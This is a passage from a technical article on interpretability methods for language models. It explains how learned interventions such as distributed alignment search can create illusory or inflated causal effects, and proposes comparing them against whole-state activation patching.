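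Some divergence is harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one number, which is normally 1 for some inputs and 3 for others. Replacing a 3 with a 1 may create a combination of activations that the network never normally produces, but the output stays the same because the sign does. More generally, Grant and colleagues consider a change harmless for many claims if adding it to any of the relevant activations leaves the output unchanged.

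Pernicious divergence activates pathways that are silent in normal runs. Their example has four numbers h₁ to h₄, which feed three units that can't go below zero:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if the sum of the units is above zero, and "class B" otherwise. Class A consists of the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B consists of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

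| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Both B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through the third unit, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher could not detect this from the answers alone.

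Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the network. The patched activation gives "A" when the context number is below 0.75 but "C" when it is above. No natural activation gives "C" at any context number up to 1. Grant and colleagues therefore advise reporting divergence and repeating interventions in varied contexts, though they accept that nobody can test every context.

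The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. Grant and colleagues describe a test that subtracts the closest natural activation for the intended class from the patched activation, adds the difference to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. In the three-neuron network, the natural activation with output 5 is (5, 0, 5), and the illusory patch differs from it by (−2, 2, −4). Adding this difference to any activation changes the output by 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the patch would count as harmless under this test. That conclusion is reasonable if the claim is only about the output, but wrong if the claim is about which neuron carries x.

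### Training the search to stay close to natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence to DAS. For each patch, they collect natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation is supposed to have, and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

where h′ is the patched activation and cos is the cosine similarity. A weight ε sets how much the penalty counts relative to the usual DAS loss. On the price task that earlier work had studied in Alpaca, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Natural examples with exactly the right values were rare in that dataset, so the team had to generate them.

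They also tried replacing the DAS loss with a version of the penalty that applies only along the directions assigned to the variables. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Divergence along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed about the same, at 0.997 with the DAS loss and 0.9988 with the penalty alone.

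The penalty gave a higher IIA than the DAS loss when searches trained on closely spaced classes were tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 searches, divergence in training explained 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the test classes. This suggests that divergence can signal poor generalisation, but all 30 searches used the same kind of artificial data, and it is unclear whether the relationship holds in language models.

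Staying close to an average does not guarantee a normal pathway either. In the example with three units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This activation never occurs naturally, and the network classifies it as B. Moving the patched activations there would stop the use of the hidden pathway, but it would also undo the second patch, which had worked through a unit that class A normally uses.

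Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than copying the whole source activation would. A patch can therefore activate such a pathway without being unusually large.

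## Comparing a learned intervention with copying the whole state

Patching along a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though the whole-activation patch also replaces everything along that direction. In CausalGym, DAS with a single direction has an average log odds ratio of 10.74 across the benchmark's 29 tasks on Pythia-1B, compared with 4.23 for whole-state patching. At all nine model sizes that Arora and colleagues tested, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on a typical task.

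Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a similar excess in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They wrote short film reviews from a template, with either two positive or two negative words, and searched for a direction that carries the sentiment. In Pythia-1.4B, patching along a single DAS direction closed 109.8 percent of the gap between the model's answers to a negative and a positive review, whereas copying the whole activation closes 100 percent.

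A learned intervention on part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation, so a larger effect is not always better evidence. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz used whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They traced most of the learned intervention's excess effect to its training objective.

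### What copying the whole activation measures

The total effect T is the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer when the source input replaces the base input. Whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T if it copies the activations at every token position of a layer, provided the two inputs have the same length, or if it copies the final activation, which is the last layer's output at the last token. In both cases, the later computation depends only on what was copied, so the patched run ends with the same output as the source run.

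Copying the whole activation at a single position in a middle layer can have an effect G that differs from T, because later layers still receive the base's activations from the other positions. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" as the base, and used a source with two negative words. In an early layer, copying the activation at either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

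G can also exceed T. In Pythia-410M, copying the activations at both sentiment words moved the answer by about 120 percent of T in two layers. An effect above T at a single site is therefore not necessarily too large, and the right comparison there is with G.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_source − h_base be the change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the directions in which the activation would have to move to raise them. For small changes, adding a vector v to the base activation changes the log odds by about w · v. Copying the whole activation adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length one adds (d · Δ) d, so its effect is

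e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split Δ into perpendicular components, their effects add up to w · Δ. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole of Δ only if the others have a negative combined effect. This holds only to first order, because it ignores the curvature of the network's response.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with an activation of two numbers. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), so the input changes only the first number, and w = (1, 1), so raising either number raises the log odds.

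| Copied part | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The last two directions are at right angles, and their effects add up to 1. The direction with the largest effect raises the second number by 0.354, although the input never changes that number. Copying the other direction as well would undo this increase. The effects 1.207 and −0.207 are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), which is the symmetric part of wΔᵀ, so no single direction can have an effect outside this range. The direction (1, 0) isolates the change exactly, but it has a smaller effect than a direction that also alters the second number.

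How large the excess can get depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. If d lies between them at an angle φ from Δ, then

e(d) = ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½‖w‖‖Δ‖ [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

This is largest at φ = θ/2, where d lies halfway between the two vectors and the second cosine is 1. The whole activation has an effect of ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the maximum ratio is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees (the angle in the example), 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still does, as in the subspace illusion. The formula also shows that patching along Δ or along w has the same effect as copying the whole activation.

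A search has to find one direction for many pairs of inputs. When all pairs contrast the same two answers, their gradients at the final activation are nearly parallel, and the formula holds with averages over the pairs. Using more directions then doesn't raise the maximum effect. When the answers vary, a single direction may have less effect than copying the whole state. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but any single direction has an average effect of ½.

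### How the objective chooses a direction

Suppose the log odds are −2 on the base input and +2 on the source input, so T = 4. Suppose also that two candidate directions would raise the log odds to +2 and +6, and that the model chooses between only two words. Three training objectives rank the candidates differently:

| Log odds after patching | Probability of the source's answer | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Divergence |
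|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |
| +6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 16 | 0.038 |

Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, is −log p, where p is the probability of the source's answer. It keeps falling as p rises, so training favours the second direction even though the source input itself only takes the log odds to +2. Tigges and colleagues trained on the difference between the two answers' logits, which has no upper limit. A squared error, (e − T)², is smallest when the patch's effect, e, equals the effect of changing the input, T.

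The last column measures how far the patched run's predictions are from those of the source run. Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed this objective for steering models, in a method called CDAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argued that objectives which maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the intervention from DAS but minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

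where P and Q are the probabilities of every possible next token in the patched run and the source run, and KL is the same measure of difference as in the variational code. The divergence is zero only if the two runs make identical predictions, so overshooting increases it.

### The excess just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these objectives on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final activation, where the effect of whole-state patching is known to be T. They excluded model-task combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168. In 1,124 of these, they found a direction whose effect on new pairs was clearly above T.

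DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of those 1,124 combinations. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T, depending on the model. When DAS was trained with squared error from the same starting directions, its effect differed from T by a median of 3 percent. With the divergence, the median effects ranged from 0.91 T to 1.06 T, although individual effects ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T. Since only the objective changed, this is strong evidence that cross-entropy causes the excess here.

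The excess is so large because the average change and the gradient are far from aligned. The median angle between them was 79.7 degrees on tasks with two answers, excluding one model that limits its logits. At that angle, the formula allows a ratio of about 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz could use the angle from the training pairs to predict the largest effect on the test pairs before training any direction. The median error for each model was between 2 and 6 percent.

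Most of the 28 exceptions came from tasks in which the base's answer was always "ever", which the models gave a probability of less than 1 percent. Lowering the base answer's logit reduces cross-entropy only in proportion to that answer's probability, so making "ever" even less likely would have reduced the search's loss by almost nothing. A direction that maximises the log odds would have made "ever" less likely.

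Testing on new examples doesn't always remove the excess. DAS still exceeded T on name-completion sentences from new templates in all 13 models tested with two names. The excess disappeared on some larger changes of template or sentence construction, mostly because no single direction exceeded T there.

The results on CausalGym's agreement tasks might have another explanation, because the pairs can change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun offset some of the effect of changing the number, copying the whole state would have a smaller effect than copying the number alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. On these pairs, the median effect of DAS ranged from 1.20 T to 2.14 T, almost the same as on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

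### The excess inside the network

In the middle of a network, one has to measure G separately at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it for 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. Each site was one word or phrase in one layer, and they patched the activation at the last token of that word or phrase. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could affect.

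Some sites might matter only in combination with others, which would make G too low a reference. The team therefore also copied each site together with one other word or phrase in the same layer, and measured how much the site added. They used the training pairs to choose the larger of this added effect and the effect of the site alone, then measured the chosen effect on the test pairs and called it G*. DAS still showed an excess over G* at 15,998 sites. This excess made up 51 to 64 percent of its total effect, depending on the model and the way of adding up the sites.

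At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another site. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten was at least 0.43 T. A researcher who used only DAS could wrongly conclude that the network carries the concept through these sites.

Much of the excess comes from attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, which determines how much information it takes from there. If a is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation, copying the whole activation changes the score by about a · Δ, and copying one direction changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), the same formula as before with a in place of w. Even if copying the whole activation would not change the score, copying the halfway direction can raise it by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖, so the head takes more information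 from that position than it normally would.

The team measured this by freezing all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58 percent of the total excess of DAS over G, but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where only DAS had an effect, freezing removed 75 percent.

The choice of target matters more inside the network than at the final activation. Most sites on their own produce much less than T, so a squared error with T as its target no longer removes the excess over G. The median excess was 0.09 T, close to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. When the team used each site's own G as the target instead, the learned effects closely followed G. But this requires measuring G first, so the size of the learned effect adds no independent evidence about how much the site contributes.

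The divergence has the same weakness, because its target is the output of the complete source run. The team tested it at 4,630 sites where G* was not clearly above zero. It produced an effect at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy and 4,354 for the squared error aimed at T. Matching the source's predictions prevents most overshooting at the final activation but doesn't stop the search from creating effects at sites the network barely uses.

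The excess doesn't require training on the output. The team computed the average difference between the two classes and the average gradient at each site. Patching along either direction gave a total effect slightly below that of whole-state patching. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect, as the two-dimensional example would suggest. These totals exclude the name-completion tasks, where a sentence's class doesn't determine its answer.

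### Re-analysing CausalGym and the sentiment direction

CausalGym's published scores show the same difference between objectives. With each task at each model size counted separately, DAS clearly outscores whole-state patching in 251 of 261 cases. The other methods, which don't train on the effect of the intervention, do so in only 112 of 1,740 cases.

The smallest model, Pythia-14M, is an extreme case. In one task, it should continue a sentence with "ever" if the subject begins with "No" and with "never" if it begins with "The". It is right only 38 percent of the time. The log odds ratio is 0.10 for whole-state patching and 5.50 for DAS. The DAS score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 245, but it clearly isn't evidence that the model has learned the rule.

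Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences. This error matters when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens, and it affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After correcting it, they reran those tasks on the five smallest Pythia models. The difference between class averages now scored 96 to 98 percent of the whole-state score, up from 58 to 78 percent, and the linear probes reached 96 to 100 percent. The published scores were therefore too low for both methods on these tasks. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

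The control task with arbitrary answer words supports the same conclusion. On Pythia-1B, whole-state patching has an average selectivity of 4.29 and DAS has 3.34, so subtracting the control score removes DAS's lead. But selectivity compares whole tasks, while copying the activation provides a reference at each site.

The comparison leaves some of CausalGym's conclusions intact. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B chooses between "any" and "some" after openings such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". They concluded that information about the negation moves to "that", then to "has", then to the main verb. Copying the whole activation has its largest effects along the same path. But DAS also has an effect of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where copying the whole activation has an effect of at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least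 97 percent of the DAS effect there.

The evidence for an excess is much weaker in the sentiment study. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran its code on seven models, with only 22 to 28 test prompts each. For Pythia-1.4B, the score was 114.7 percent, with an interval of 85.0 to 137.4 percent after accounting for choosing the best layer. The published 109.8 percent is therefore compatible with no excess. Across the seven models, scores ranged from 79.0 to 198.8 percent. The highest score, for Pythia-410M, was clearly above 100 percent only before correcting for the small number of prompts.

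The sentiment code also trained the direction by patching it at the adjective, but the published score comes from patching it at every position, so training never directly optimized that score. On sentences from real film reviews, Tigges and colleagues reported only 47.0 percent for the same method.

### Why accuracy can hide the excess

IIA depends only on whether a patch produces the predicted answer, not on how far it moves the log odds. In the worked example with log odds, the directions that reach +2 and +6 both count as successes. Their accuracies differ only on pairs where the smaller effect isn't enough to produce the predicted answer, for instance where one direction reaches −0.5 and the other +1.

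At the final activation, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Its accuracy was significantly higher than whole-state patching's in only 555 of them. In 317, both methods got every test pair right, so any excess could not have shown up in accuracy. Inside the network, DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 sites, and its accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of those.

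Two directions with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much of their effect the network itself produces, so the change in log odds is worth reporting too.

### A reporting check, applied to a film review

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect e:

1. Measure G*, the effect of copying the whole activation at the same site, alone or in combination with another site, and give a confidence interval. If the patch covers the final activation or every position of a layer, use T.
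2. Report the ratio e/G*. If its interval lies above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If G* isn't clearly above zero but e is, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned intervention with attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check on the review with "sweet" and "cherished" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with all effects given as multiples of T.

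| Site | e | G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Final activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The learned effect is far larger at "cherished" in layer 10 than at "sweet" in layer 2, but whole-state patching has a larger effect at "sweet". The ratio of 8.5 has an interval of 7.8 to 9.3, so chance can't explain it. Freezing attention reduces the learned effect at "cherished" to about the level of G*, which suggests that the direction works mainly by making later layers attend more to that word. The learned effect at "I" is not evidence that the network uses that site. Freezing attention changes nothing at the final activation, because no attention layers follow it.

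The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the second site for G*. It needs no gradients and works for a direction found by any method.

### Where the comparison falls short

The check measures the size of an effect and can't show that a direction represents the concept. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation, so it would pass the check. Their direction in GPT-2's residual stream would show an excess, because it lowered the logit difference more than copying the whole activation did, yet other evidence suggests that the model uses that direction. An excess means that part of the effect goes beyond what the network produces at the site, but the rest may be genuine.

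A ratio below one isn't evidence against a direction either. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured e by patching one site alone, while G* can include what that site adds in combination with another site. G* can also be too low, because it misses effects that require three or more sites together or pass only through the earlier tokens of a phrase.

Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer. The most informative pairs in the price task don't meet this condition, because both inputs have the answer "No" but the algorithm predicts "Yes" after the intervention. Copying the whole final activation would give "No", so a successful search would have to produce an answer that whole-state patching can't. The same problem arises in benchmarks that require one attribute of a city to change while the others stay the same.

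The first-order theory is accurate at the final activation, except in Gemma-2-9B, the model that limits its logits. It is much less accurate inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The measured comparison between e and G* doesn't depend on the theory, so these errors affect the explanation of the excess more than the evidence for it.

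All the models were base models, without chat training. The tests inside the network used only single directions, and they covered the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three tasks. At the final activation, the excess grew with model size. Across three model families, the ratio of DAS's effect to T rose by 16 to 29 percent on a typical task from the smallest of three model sizes to the largest.
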